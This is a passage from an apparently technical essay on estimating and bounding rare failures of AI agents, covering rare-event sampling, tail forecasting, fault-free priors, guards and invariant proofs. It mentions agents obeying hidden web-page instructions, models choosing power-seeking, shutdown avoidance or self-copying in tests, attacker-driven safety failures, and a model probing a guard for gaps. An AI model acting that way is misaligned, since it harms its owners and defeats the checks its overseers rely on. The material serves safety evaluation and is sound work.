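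Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to a model's internal state, the numbers it computes just before it chooses a token, rather than to text. They score each state by how far the target token is ahead of or behind the highest-ranked other token, and the event occurs when this margin reaches zero. They fit a probability distribution to the states that ordinary inputs produce, draw states from it and discard those with the lowest margins. Then they copy the rest, move the copies at random within the current level and repeat. They tested this on models with one, two and four layers and on tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

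Wu and Hilton's importance-sampling methods, which search through input text, often found no input that produced the rarest tokens and so gave estimates of zero. Another of their methods recombines parts of internal states as though they were independent, and its estimates tended to be too high. Splitting was the least biased, but its errors varied more from token to token.

Which method is best depends on how much worse it is to underestimate a danger than to overestimate it. Parulekar and Liu score each estimate p̂ against the true value p with

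loss = ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrated from p to p̂.

This score is "proper", meaning that reporting one's true estimate gives the best score on average. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. When α is 1.5, an estimate ten times too low receives about the same penalty as one ten times too high. Under that setting, splitting came first on two of the three models and tied on the third. When α is 2, the low estimate receives nearly five times the penalty of the high one, and the method that overestimates came first. An owner deciding whether to release an agent may reasonably prefer the second ranking.

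The last of the splitting methods learns its measure of progress from examples. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) takes internal representations of known failures and successes and scores each new case by how close it lies to the failures. The paper first tests this on a handwritten-digit classifier, using a million random distortions of each image to establish reliable true failure rates. These averaged 4.03 in 1,000. The new method gave between 4.02 and 4.03 in 1,000, while an established form of splitting gave 9.6.

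Wang and colleagues then estimated how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would break its safety rules if a fraction η of its users were attackers. Another language model played the attackers, and a third judged the responses. For η between 0.001 and 0.1, the estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average. The reference values were uncertain by about 28%, so the true error could be much larger than 2.6%. The attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, so failures were rare mainly because this rate was multiplied by η, which Wang and colleagues chose rather than measured. They also assumed that ordinary users cause almost no failures. On a different style of attack, the error was about 42% until they recalibrated the method with labelled examples of that style.

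Wang and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the probability that their estimate exceeds the true value by a factor of 1/δ or more is at most δ. At δ = 0.05, for example, the estimate has at most a 5% chance of being twenty or more times too high. The guarantee does not limit how far the estimate can fall below the true value, which is what an owner would most want to know.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases

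Importance sampling and splitting look for the rare event itself, whereas tail extrapolation measures how quickly the worst cases get worse as a test grows and assumes that the trend continues. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, apply it to differences between queries. For each query they measure an "elicitation probability", the chance that one sampled response shows the unwanted behaviour. Even a probability far below one is informative, because two queries that a model always refused in testing may have elicitation probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a trillion.

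They convert each elicitation probability p into a score ψ = −log(−log p), which increases with p. Let S(ψ) be the fraction of queries that score above ψ. For the highest scores they fit a straight line,

log S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative.

The worst of n queries lies roughly where S(ψ) = 1/n, so its score grows in proportion to the logarithm of n. Equivalently, −log p, where p is the query's elicitation probability, shrinks as a power of n. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, and under this law it shrinks by a quarter again with each further tenfold increase in n. The worst of 10,000 queries would then have a probability of about 10⁻⁴·⁵, and the worst of 100,000 about 10⁻³·⁴, or 1 in 2,400.

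The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under broad conditions, the largest of many random values tends to follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel distribution, whose tail gives the straight line. They fit the line to only the ten highest scores in the test.

In their main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. In most tests, the behaviour was a single fixed sentence that reveals harmful information, because calculating a model's probability of producing a given sentence takes little compute. They used a small set of queries to forecast the highest probability that any query in a large set would elicit the behaviour, then compared the forecast with the actual value. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000,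 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

Across all combinations of test size and deployment size for this task, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. For the average to be that high, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, was too low 72% of the time and had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

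Jones and colleagues also forecast the probability that at least one of n queries produces the harmful sentence when the model answers each query once. This probability could be high even when no single query was likely to produce the sentence. Forecasts made from tests of 1,000 queries, for deployments of up to 500,000 queries, were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average.

Another experiment, closer to what an agent does, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different sets of instructions for roles such as sales or medical assistant. With these instructions, it answered two-choice questions in which the bad option meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.06 orders of magnitude on average. In the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test set had made the bad choice more likely than the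 good one, the error was 0.19 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. But a model's choices between two written options may be a poor guide to what it does with real tools.

These forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, with test and deployment queries drawn from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users change their habits or attackers learn from their failures. The curve they chose also takes the worst query's elicitation probability towards one as n grows without limit, whatever the model or behaviour. Another of the three types of distribution has an upper limit that no query exceeds, and ten points from a small test may not be enough to tell the two types apart.

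### When the search misses a route

An importance-sampling estimate can look precise and still be badly wrong. Suppose that in 100 million runs, an agent deletes a customer's files 4 times because it confuses two folder names and 6 times because it obeys an instruction hidden in a web page. The true rate is 10 in 100 million. The tester thinks only of confused folder names and trains a proposal that deletes files this way in half of its runs but obeys a hidden instruction in only one run in a million.

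In a test with 1,000 runs of this proposal, there is a 99.9% chance that no hidden instruction succeeds. The tester then sees about 500 deletions, all with the same weight, and reports a rate of 4 in 100 million with a relative error of 3%. This estimate is 60% too low, and nothing in the sample shows it. In about one test in a thousand, a hidden instruction does succeed, and that run's weight is so large that the estimate rises to about 600 times the true rate. The average over all possible tests equals the true rate, but a tester who runs only one will almost certainly get the low estimate.

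Liu and colleagues produced an error of almost the same size by changing the definition of the event. They first used two proposal-based methods to estimate how often TinyStories-33M writes a highly toxic story, and both estimates were within 8% of the reference value. Then they lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the samples. The true rate rose from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000, but the reused samples gave estimates of 11.3 and 12.1, about 60% too low, because the proposals had learned to produce highly toxic stories and seldom produced mildly toxic ones. Estimates from weighted ensemble samples, which come from the original model, stayed within about 2% of the true rate under the better binning schemes.

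A proposal can miss a whole class of failures even when the runs it produces have perfectly even weights, so testers can be misled when they judge it by evenness, as they often do. Yang and colleagues point out that testers cannot certify from observed weights that a proposal covers routes nobody has seen. A surrogate that leaves out a type of failure can hide that type completely, whereas one that includes harmless runs only wastes samples. Splitting has a similar weakness, because testers will usually discard the runs that lead to a kind of violation that shows few signs until the last moment.

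The tester can check the proposal against failures already known from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) or past incidents, by computing the weight p(y)/q(y) for each transcript. If a weight is far larger than those of the sampled failures, the proposal samples that kind of failure too rarely. The tester can also build a second proposal from a different idea of how the agent might fail. If the two estimates disagree, at least one proposal has missed some failures, but even if they agree, both could have missed the same ones.

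### From one response to a lifetime of use

Most of these numbers are probabilities for a single response. Suppose an evaluator estimates that each response from an agent has a 2 in a billion chance of deleting a customer's files, and the agent produces 500 responses per episode. The hazard per episode is then 500 × 2 × 10⁻⁹, or one in a million. This gives the same confidence horizon as before, about 10,000 episodes for a 99% chance of no deletion. A fleet that completes a million episodes a day completes that many in less than 15 minutes.

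Errors in the estimated failure rate also affect the predictions based on it. With 128 samples, Yang and colleagues estimated the rates of their rarest events to roughly a factor of 15. If the true rate here could be 15 times higher or lower than the estimate, the confidence horizon is between 670 and 150,000 episodes, and the chance of a day without a deletion is between less than one in a million and 94%.

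The multiplication also assumes that every response has the same probability of a violation, but iterative unalignment and the weighted ensemble method estimate that probability for one fixed prompt. An agent's prompt includes its instructions, the web pages it has read and everything it has done so far, so it changes with each response. The lifetime figure depends on the average probability over all these prompts, and a few bad ones can account for most of it. If one prompt in 100,000 leads to a deletion 1% of the time, those prompts alone contribute 1 in 10 million per response. That is fifty times the evaluator's estimate, and the evaluator would probably not have chosen one of them to test.

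Like the rule of three, the calculation assumes that neither the agent nor its surroundings change. The estimate covers only the event that the evaluator specified. To bound the chance of any violation, the owner has to add up the probabilities of every kind of violation, and the sum omits any kind that nobody thought of. The figure would be meaningless for an agent that behaves well under all test conditions and badly elsewhere.

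Detecting very rare failures also requires a very accurate checker. Suppose the true failure rate is one in a billion and the checker wrongly flags one harmless response in a million. Then about 1,000 of every 1,001 flagged responses are harmless, and the estimate mostly measures the checker's mistakes. A proposal trained to trigger the checker may learn to produce these false alarms before it produces real failures. A person therefore has to read a sample of the flagged responses, taking their weights into account.

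Even if every assumption holds, a positive estimate of a constant failure rate supports only the bounded claim, and an estimate of zero is not evidence that the agent will never fail. Yang and colleagues tried a competing method on token events of known probability. The method explores possible outputs by making a series of small changes to them. It found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000, although all of them could happen.

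## What if the agent might have no dangerous fault at all?

An agent with a constant hazard above zero will eventually commit a violation, so evidence that the hazard is low cannot support a claim about all future time. Such a claim requires some chance that the hazard is exactly zero. This is a reasonable hope for some software. A program that compares a temperature reading with a limit may be correct, and it will then stay correct for as long as the hardware works. Engineers call a program fault-free if it contains no fault that could cause the kind of failure they are concerned about in its intended use.

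Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, describe two ways of arguing that critical software is good enough. In the statistical approach, engineers run the program under realistic conditions and infer a limit on its failure rate. In the "perfectionist" approach, engineers review the design, inspect the code and prove what they can, to become confident that the program has no faults. In Bertolino and Strigini's experience, the people who build and approve life-critical software usually think this second way. They add another round of checking to raise the chance that no dangerous fault remains, although assessors then tend to translate the result into a failure rate.

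A claim that a program has no faults can be easier to believe than a claim that its failure rate is one in a billion. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) points out that claiming a tiny failure rate seems to concede that the program has faults. A claim that it has none can instead rest on a design simple enough for its designers to have got right.

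### A floor under the survival probability

Let P_p be the probability, in an evaluator's judgement, that an agent is fault-free. A fault-free agent survives any number of episodes, so the probability of T episodes without a violation is

S(T) = P_p + (1 − P_p) × P(no violation in T episodes, if the agent has a fault).

The last term cannot be negative, so S(T) ≥ P_p for every T. An evaluator who is 90% sure that an agent is fault-free can be at least 90% sure that it will never commit a violation, which is a "probably never" claim with ε = 0.1. This claim does not require independent episodes, so Salako and Zhao's doubts about correlated tests do not affect it. It also holds if some situations become more common after release, as long as the claim of fault-freeness covers them.

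P_p describes the evaluator's uncertainty, since the agent either has a dangerous fault or does not. If a thousand copies run the same software, a P_p of 0.9 means there is a 90% chance that no copy ever fails and a 10% chance that all of them have the same fault. It doesn't mean that about a hundred of them will fail.

Bertolino and Strigini compare the two approaches for three systems. The last column below adds the failure rate each system would need for a 90% chance of a lifetime without failure.

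| System | Uses in its lifetime | Survival if it fails once in 1,000 uses | Once in 10 million | Once in a billion | Rate needed for 90% survival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear protection system, 30 years | 60 | 94% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 1 in 570 |
| Flight-critical system, 400 airliners for 30 years | 3.6 million | about 0 | 70% | 99.6% | 1 in 34 million |
| Critical system in a million cars for 10 years | 3 billion | about 0 | about 0 | 5% | 1 in 28 billion |

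By the rule of three, about 1,700 clean tests would support the rate the nuclear system needs. The car system would need about 85 billion tests. A justified P_p of 0.9 would be enough for all three systems, because it does not depend on the number of uses.

However, even a P_p of 0.99 doesn't measure how badly the system behaves in the remaining 1% of cases. Bertolino and Strigini mention two expensive systems that fell into this group. The first Space Shuttle software had a fault that would have disrupted more than one start in a hundred, and the Ariane 5 rocket's guidance system had a fault that was certain to cause the loss of the mission. A single realistic test can rule out a fault like Ariane's, so testing is still worthwhile when the main argument is that the system is fault-free.

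### What clean tests add

Clean tests should raise the evaluator's confidence above P_p, but how much depends on how often the agent would fail if it did have a fault. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, doubt that experts can supply a believable distribution for that failure rate. Weather forecasters learn to judge probabilities because they find out every day whether they were right, whereas a software expert sees few products and seldom learns their true failure rates. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore use a form of conservative Bayesian inference, asking the evaluator only for P_p and assuming the worst about everything else.

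The worst case is neither a very high hazard nor a very low one. If a faulty agent failed often, the tests would almost certainly have exposed it. If it failed extremely rarely, it would probably survive the future period too. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that the most pessimistic prediction comes from putting all of the remaining probability, 1 − P_p, on a single hazard q somewhere between these extremes. After n clean episodes, the chance of m more is then

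[P_p + (1 − P_p)(1 − q)^(n+m)] ÷ [P_p + (1 − P_p)(1 − q)^n],

and the evaluator chooses the q that makes this as small as possible.

With P_p = 0.9, 10,000 clean test episodes and a future of 50,000 episodes, the worst q, meaning the one that gives the lowest probability of a future without failure, is about 3.7 in 100,000. A faulty agent with that hazard has a 69% chance of passing all the tests, so the clean record raises the probability that the agent is fault-free only from 90% to 92.9%. If the agent is faulty, it has a 16% chance of getting through the next 50,000 episodes without failure. The overall probability of no failure in those episodes is therefore 92.9% plus 16% of the remaining 7.1%, or 94%. Other hazards give higher probabilities, such as 99.5% for a hazard of one in a million and over 99.99% for one in a thousand.

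The worst hazard changes with the length of the future, as the next table shows for the same P_p and the same tests.

| Future episodes | Worst hazard | Chance that a faulty agent passes the tests | Lowest probability of no violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 9.9 in 100,000 | 37% | 99.6% |
| 10,000 | 7.2 in 100,000 | 49% | 97.4% |
| 50,000 | 3.7 in 100,000 | 69% | 94.0% |
| 1 million | 4.7 in a million | 95% | 90.5% |
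| 10 million | 7 in 10 million | 99.3% | 90.1% |
| Unlimited | approaches zero | approaches 100% | 90% |

Over a longer future, a lower hazard is enough to cause a violation, and the tests are less likely to have detected it. Over an unlimited future, the damaging hazards include some so low that 10,000 episodes provide almost no evidence against them, so the bound falls back to P_p. A fleet that completes a million episodes a day would complete all the episodes covered by the 94% row in 72 minutes.

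A less careful choice of prior hides this. If the evaluator assumes that a faulty agent's failure rate is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the chance of 50,000 further clean episodes is 99.999%. That prior looks pessimistic because its average failure rate is one half. Strigini and Povyakalo call this conservatism deceptive, since a few clean tests rule out nearly all of the faulty agents it describes.

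One violation reduces the probability that the agent is fault-free to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as an advantage. When a supposedly faultless product fails, its makers normally either withdraw it and fix the fault, or show that something else caused the failure or that the fault is rare enough to tolerate. The fixed version is a new product, so it needs a new P_p.

### The confidence horizon and growing fleets

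In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) instead fix the required probability of no accident and solve for the confidence horizon, expressed as a multiple, k, of the length of clean operation so far. The table gives the P_p that an evaluator needs for several values of k.

| k, in amount of operation | P_p for 90% confidence | For 95% | For 99% | Same horizon in calendar time, if the fleet grows steadily |
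| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% | 9.05 |
| 10 | 86% | 93% | 99% | 2.32 |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% | 1.45 |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% | 0.095 |
| 0.04 | 0.9% | 7% | 53% | 0.020 |

The tests help most in the lower rows. Under the rule of three, an evaluator needs 60 clean tests per deployed episode for 95% confidence. One who gives the agent an even chance of being fault-free needs only five per episode. In the top row, the test record adds almost nothing, so the evaluator must start out about as confident as they want to end up.

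For a fleet of constant size, k is also a multiple of calendar time. At k = 5, five clean years would cover the remaining 25 years of a system with a planned life of 30. If the fleet is growing, the same amount of operation takes less time. Suppose a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, starting from none. The number of vehicles grows in proportion to the time t, so their total operation grows in proportion to t². The horizon ends when the total reaches k + 1 times its present value. If that takes a further time h, then

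(t + h)² = (k + 1)t², so h = (√(k + 1) − 1)t.

With k = 5, a clean year supports about another year and five months instead of five years. The rate of production doesn't matter as long as it is constant. Bishop and colleagues calculate that if production suddenly quadruples after five clean years, the horizon drops from 7.2 years to 4.5 and takes another three clean years to recover.

Use of a software agent can grow much faster than a fleet of cars. If its total operation doubles every three months, the total reaches six times its present value in about eight months, so with k = 5 the horizon stays at about eight months however long the clean record becomes. An owner can also add copies overnight. Ten copies that run for a year without a violation support 50 copy-years of further operation, which a thousand copies would use up in 18 days.

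### Where the probability could come from

For long deployments, nearly all of the confidence comes from P_p, which is also the hardest number to justify. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two sources of evidence for it. A company may have built a series of similar products by the same process, all apparently without faults. Or it may know how many faults to expect before checking and what share of them its checks catch. Either way, people can know only that a past product passed close scrutiny and ran for a long time without failing, not that it was fault-free.

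Zhao and colleagues calculated how much a company's track record could contribute. In a simplified example, an evaluator starts with a 5% doubt that the company's process produces fault-free systems at least 90% of the time. Ten earlier products, each with 10,000 failure-free uses, reduce this doubt to 2.1%. Extending each product's record to a million uses makes almost no difference, but fifty products with 10,000 uses each reduce the doubt to 0.05%. Zhao and colleagues thought few companies would have that many similar products. A developer of language models has few comparable predecessors, and probably knows of failures in most of them.

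The example assumes that every faulty product fails once in 1,000 uses. Without such an assumption, a clean track record can even increase the doubt, in one case from 5% to 8.3%, because a process that makes very reliable but not fault-free products would produce the same record.

An evaluator who cannot justify giving any probability to a hazard of exactly zero can instead claim "effective fault-freeness", meaning that the hazard is probably below some very small value q_S. Over a period much shorter than 1/q_S episodes, the calculation gives nearly the same answer as for a hazard of zero. Over an unlimited period, the claim provides no support, because the worst-case hazard is then q_S itself and the probability of survival falls to zero. Bishop and colleagues add that clean operation alone cannot lower the bound below q_S. With a q_S of one in 1,000, the bound is still no lower than that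 after a billion clean episodes, unless other evidence supports a smaller value.

In later work, the same researchers concentrated on what happens when the claim is wrong. In 2024, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, considered a system with a claimed failure rate of at most q_L, a probability p_L that the claim is correct, and a worst plausible rate of q_H if it is not. The chance of an accident in the next use is then at most

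p_L q_L + (1 − p_L) q_H.

If q_L is one in a billion, p_L is 99% and q_H is one in 1,000, this comes to about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the claimed rate. Lowering q_L, even to zero, makes almost no difference. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) had applied the same reasoning to the safety report on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, and concluded that the report should not be the final word because its argument might be flawed.

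One remedy is to reduce q_H. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, recommends giving evidence for a "backup" claim that the failure rate would still be below some modest limit if the main claim were false. Safety analyses often contain such evidence, but their formal arguments leave it out because it would be superfluous if the main claim were certain. A backup claim that makes q_H ten times smaller also makes the early risk about ten times smaller, though it stops adding anything after enough failure-free operation.

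In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) work out the worst case for evaluators who can state more than P_p. Suppose an evaluator thinks an agent is 90% likely to be fault-free, 9% likely to have a hazard above one in a million, and 1% likely to have a fault with a lower hazard. Five million clean episodes would rule out nearly all of the 9%. The probability of never committing a violation would then be at least 0.9 out of the remaining 0.9106, or 98.8%. So clean tests can strengthen a claim about unlimited operation, which they could not do when P_p was the evaluator's only input.

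The improvement depends on believing that any fault would probably cause a violation more than once in a million episodes. Strigini and Povyakalo had warned that such beliefs are hard to support, since experiments can hardly show that a very unlikely event is impossible. Salako and Muhammad also show that more cautious assumptions can require much more testing. Under a uniform prior, three claims each need 4,602 clean uses. The same claims need between about 39,000 and 52,000 when Salako and Muhammad keep only that prior's probabilities for three broad ranges and assume the worst within each.

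### Can a language model have zero hazard?

Bishop and colleagues thought that a failure probability of zero was plausible for very simple systems, but not in general for the control software of self-driving vehicles, which is complex and relies heavily on machine learning. Language models have a further problem because they choose their words at random. For each token i in its vocabulary, a model computes a score z_i, and ordinary sampling turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula

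p_i = e^(z_i/τ) ÷ Σ_j e^(z_j/τ),

where τ, the temperature, controls how random the choice is. Since e raised to any finite power is above zero, every token has some probability of appearing. So does every finite text, including a command that deletes a customer's files.

This probability can be extremely small. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and no two scores differ by more than 40, each token has a probability of at least 4 × 10⁻²³ at a temperature of 1, and a particular 20-token command has a probability of at least about 10⁻⁴⁴⁷. That minimum applies in every context, so an agent that ran forever would eventually write the command with probability one. If writing it is enough to delete the files, the agent's P_p is exactly zero.

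Nobody will run 10⁴⁴⁷ episodes, so an agent with a hazard that low would be effectively fault-free in any real deployment. But the formula gives only a lower limit, and the actual probability may be far higher. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) repeatedly sampled a model's answers to JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, and found a 90% probability that the model answers at least one of them safely less than 2% of the time. One answer per request would not be enough to measure how often the model fails on the worst request.

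Developers can also exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Every other token then has a probability of exactly zero, but only in that context. Suppose an agent is about to name the folder it will delete and gives "temp" a probability of 97% and "customers" 1%. With p set to 0.95, only "temp" remains, so the agent cannot name the wrong folder. Later, after a long discussion of customer records, it gives "temp" 90% and "customers" 8%. Both now remain, and the chance of the wrong folder is 8.2% once their probabilities are rescaled to add up to one.

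If the agent always picks the most probable token and its computation is exactly repeatable, each context either leads to a violation or does not, as in conventional software. The only randomness is in which contexts arise. This gives "fault-free" a clear meaning: no context that could arise in use leads to a violation. A language model could meet this condition, but it is hard to see what evidence would justify a high P_p. There are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, and the model has no simple design from which to argue that all the relevant ones are safe.

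### A simple guard

A more promising approach is to make the violation impossible whatever the model writes. For example, the owner can route every deletion through a guard, a small program that blocks deletions outside a temporary folder. The hazard of deleting a customer's files is zero if three conditions hold: the guard has no fault, the operating system and hardware beneath it work correctly, and the agent has no other way to delete files. P_p becomes the probability that all three conditions hold, and the model's random sampling no longer matters.

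Bertolino and Strigini thought that a probability above 90% that a program has no faults could be plausible if the program performs a very simple function in a few lines of code, with few branches, and engineers have put much effort into checking it. They also allowed for a claim about only one kind of failure, if a formal proof rules it out.

Littlewood and John Rushby showed how to combine a complex component with a simple one that may be fault-free, a result that Zhao and colleagues restate. If the model attempts a forbidden deletion in one episode out of 10,000, and the guard has a 1% chance of having a fault, the chance of a forbidden deletion in a given episode is at most the product, one in a million. The bound assumes that a faulty guard misses every attempt, so it holds even if the model searches for gaps in the guard, as long as the rate of attempts is correct.

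This one in a million averages over a 99% chance that the agent never makes a forbidden deletion and a 1% chance that it makes up to one in every 10,000 episodes. The agent therefore has at least a 99% chance of completing a million episodes without a forbidden deletion. Treating the one in a million as a constant hazard would wrongly put that chance at 37%.

A guard can only act on what it observes. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a formal study of when reliance on an AI system is justified, treats a guard as sound if it accepts an observation only when every situation that could have produced it is acceptable. Suppose the guard receives a request to delete "temp/report", which may be an ordinary folder or a link to the customer's files. If the guard reads only the name, it can't tell which, so to be sound it has to refuse both. To accept the harmless request, it must also check what the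 name refers to, which makes the guard more complicated and slightly more likely to contain a fault.

For some violations, no simple guard would leave the agent useful. Whether a message misleads a customer depends on facts that are not in the message, so a sound guard that read only the message would have to block almost everything. An owner could use a second language model with access to more information as the guard, but a claim that this model has zero hazard would be as hard to justify as the same claim about the agent.

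## How can a proof cover all future time?

A proof can cover unlimited operation because it does not have to follow a system through time. It only has to cover a single step, provided that it covers that step from every state the system could be in. Lamport's invariants work this way. To prove that a system never commits a violation, an engineer finds a condition on its state and checks three things:

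1. The condition holds at the start.
2. If the condition holds now, it still holds after any step that the system could take.
3. No state that satisfies the condition is a violation.

The condition therefore holds after one step, after two, and after any number of steps. The argument doesn't depend on probability or the length of the run, so it supports the strongest claim, that the condition will never fail.

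Suppose an agent may spend at most $1,000 of its owner's money. It sends every payment to a guard for approval, and a bank makes the approved payments later. A proof can use the condition that the money paid plus the money approved but not yet paid is at most $1,000. The guard refuses any request that would take this sum over the limit, so approvals preserve the condition. When the bank makes a payment, money moves from approved to paid and the sum stays the same. The safety claim alone, that the bank has paid out at most $1,000, is too weak to serve as the condition because it fails the second check. If the bank has paid $900 and has $200 of approved payments still to make, the claim holds now, but the next payments will break it.

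As with the guard on deletions, the proof holds whatever the language model writes. But it assumes that the guard finishes one request before starting the next. If two copies of the guard each read a total of $900 and approve a payment of $80, the agent can spend $1,060.

### Two kinds of noise

The difference between an invariant and a very good test record is easiest to see in a system with a single number, x, as its state. At each step the new value is

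x′ = 0.5x + d.

Here x could be the error in a machine's temperature. The controller halves the error at every step, and the surroundings add a random disturbance d. A violation occurs if x goes above 3 or below −3.

Suppose first that d always lies between −1 and 1. Then |x| ≤ 2 is an invariant, since halving x leaves at most 1 and the disturbance adds at most 1. A system that starts in this range stays there forever.

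Now let d follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1/3. Large disturbances are very rare, but none is impossible. Even from x = 0, the next disturbance has a chance of about 2 in 10¹⁹ of carrying x out of the safe region, and the chance is higher from every other safe state. Because the chance of leaving at each step never falls below this value, the system will eventually leave with probability one. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* that the same is true for any system of this form with Gaussian disturbances and a bounded safe region.

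But the system leaves only about 6.5 times in 10¹⁵ steps, or about once in five million years at one step per second. A test of a billion steps has roughly a 1 in 150,000 chance of catching it. A fast computer could simulate enough steps of a system this simple, but if the limit were 5 instead of 3, the rate would be about 1.4 in 10³⁸ steps, and no computer could simulate enough.

The two systems are as similar as possible if the first draws its disturbances from the same bell curve as the second but redraws any larger than 1. Both will then pass any realistic test that records only whether x stayed in the safe region, even though the first is certain to stay there forever and the second is certain to leave eventually.

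A tester who recorded d itself could tell the two systems apart quickly, because the bell curve produces a disturbance larger than 1 about once in 370 steps. The test is quick only because disturbances above the cut-off are fairly common. If the first system redrew only disturbances larger than 1.5, |x| ≤ 3 would still be an invariant, but the tester would wait about 150,000 steps on average to see a disturbance that revealed the difference.

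### Barrier certificates

The invariant in this example was easy to guess. For systems with more variables, engineers can search for one by computer, using a method that Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, introduced in 2004. They consider a system that moves continuously, with its velocity ẋ = f(x, d) depending on its state x and a disturbance d. A barrier certificate is a function B of the state that satisfies three conditions:

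- B(x) > 0 in every unsafe state,
- B(x) ≤ 0 in every possible starting state,
- (∂B/∂x) f(x, d) ≤ 0 for every state and every disturbance.

The expression in the third condition is the rate at which B changes as the system moves, so B never rises. Since B starts at zero or below, the system cannot reach a state where B is positive. The engineer can prove this without working out the path the system takes.

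For a system that moves in steps, the third condition becomes B(x′) ≤ B(x). In the temperature example with |d| ≤ 1, one certificate is B(x) = max(|x|, 2) − 2, which measures how far x lies outside the range from −2 to 2. It is zero at the start and above 1 in every unsafe state. It never rises, because whenever x is outside the range, the next value is closer to zero.

To find a certificate by computer, an engineer can choose a polynomial with unknown coefficients. The three conditions then require certain polynomials never to be negative. That is hard to check in general, but a polynomial that is a sum of squares, such as x² − 2x + 2 = (x − 1)² + 1, is never negative. Efficient algorithms can search for coefficients that make the required polynomials sums of squares. If the degree of the polynomials is fixed, the computation grows only polynomially with the number of state variables.

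A failed search does not show that the system is unsafe, since the certificate may need a higher degree or a different form. Prajna (2005), in *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification*, proved that under some technical conditions every safe continuous system without randomness has a barrier certificate. *Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification* (2024) gives sufficient and necessary conditions for random systems. Even when a certificate is known to exist, finding it can be hard.

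Prajna and Jadbabaie also gave a looser version of their theorem, in which the third condition has to hold only where B is exactly zero. This version is wrong as stated. Suppose every x from 1 upwards is unsafe, and a point starts at x = −1 and moves right at a constant speed of 1. Let B(x) = x³. B is negative at the start and positive in the unsafe region. Its rate of change is 3x², which is zero at x = 0, the only place where B is zero. All the conditions hold, but the point still moves into the unsafe region. The stricter version rules out this B because 3x² is positive wherever x is not zero.

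### A probability bound with no time limit

For many random systems, no certificate can rule out every bad sequence of disturbances, and the most that a proof can offer is "probably never". The engineer then looks for a function B that is never negative, is at least λ in every unsafe state, and satisfies

E[B(x′) | x] ≤ B(x)

in every safe state, where E stands for the expected value. B may rise on some steps as long as it does not rise on average. Mathematicians call the resulting sequence of values a supermartingale. A result known as Ville's inequality then gives, for a system that starts at x₀,

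P(the system ever becomes unsafe) ≤ B(x₀)/λ.

To see why, imagine freezing the system as soon as B reaches λ. The expected value of B does not rise at any step before freezing, and B stays constant afterward, so its expected value after T steps is at most B(x₀). Let p_T be the probability that the system has frozen by step T. B is at least λ in the frozen runs and at least zero in the others, so its expected value is at least λp_T. Therefore p_T is at most B(x₀)/λ. This bound does not depend on T, so it holds however long the system runs.

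Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025), in *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, use the example of a gambler who wins a coin with probability 0.51, loses one with probability 0.49, and stops at zero. If ruin counts as the violation, B(x) = (49/51)^x is a suitable function of the gambler's x coins. Its expected value after the next bet is

0.51 × (49/51)^(x+1) + 0.49 × (49/51)^(x−1) = (49/51)^x,

so on average it neither rises nor falls. It equals 1 at zero coins, so λ is 1. A gambler who starts with 10 coins has at most a 67% chance of ever going broke, which is also the exact figure. With 100 coins the chance is 1.8%. Ruin remains possible however long the gambler plays, but the fortune tends to grow, and the hazard shrinks fast enough for the sum of all future hazards to be finite.

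The temperature system with Gaussian noise has no useful function of this kind. The system is certain to leave the safe region eventually, so any B that meets the conditions must have B(x₀) ≥ λ, which makes the bound at least 100%.

### Bounds that run out

Engineers often settle for a weaker condition, which lets the expected value of B rise by up to a small amount c at each step:

E[B(x′) | x] ≤ B(x) + c.

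After T steps the expected value is at most B(x₀) + cT, so the same argument gives

P(the system becomes unsafe within T steps) ≤ (B(x₀) + cT)/λ.

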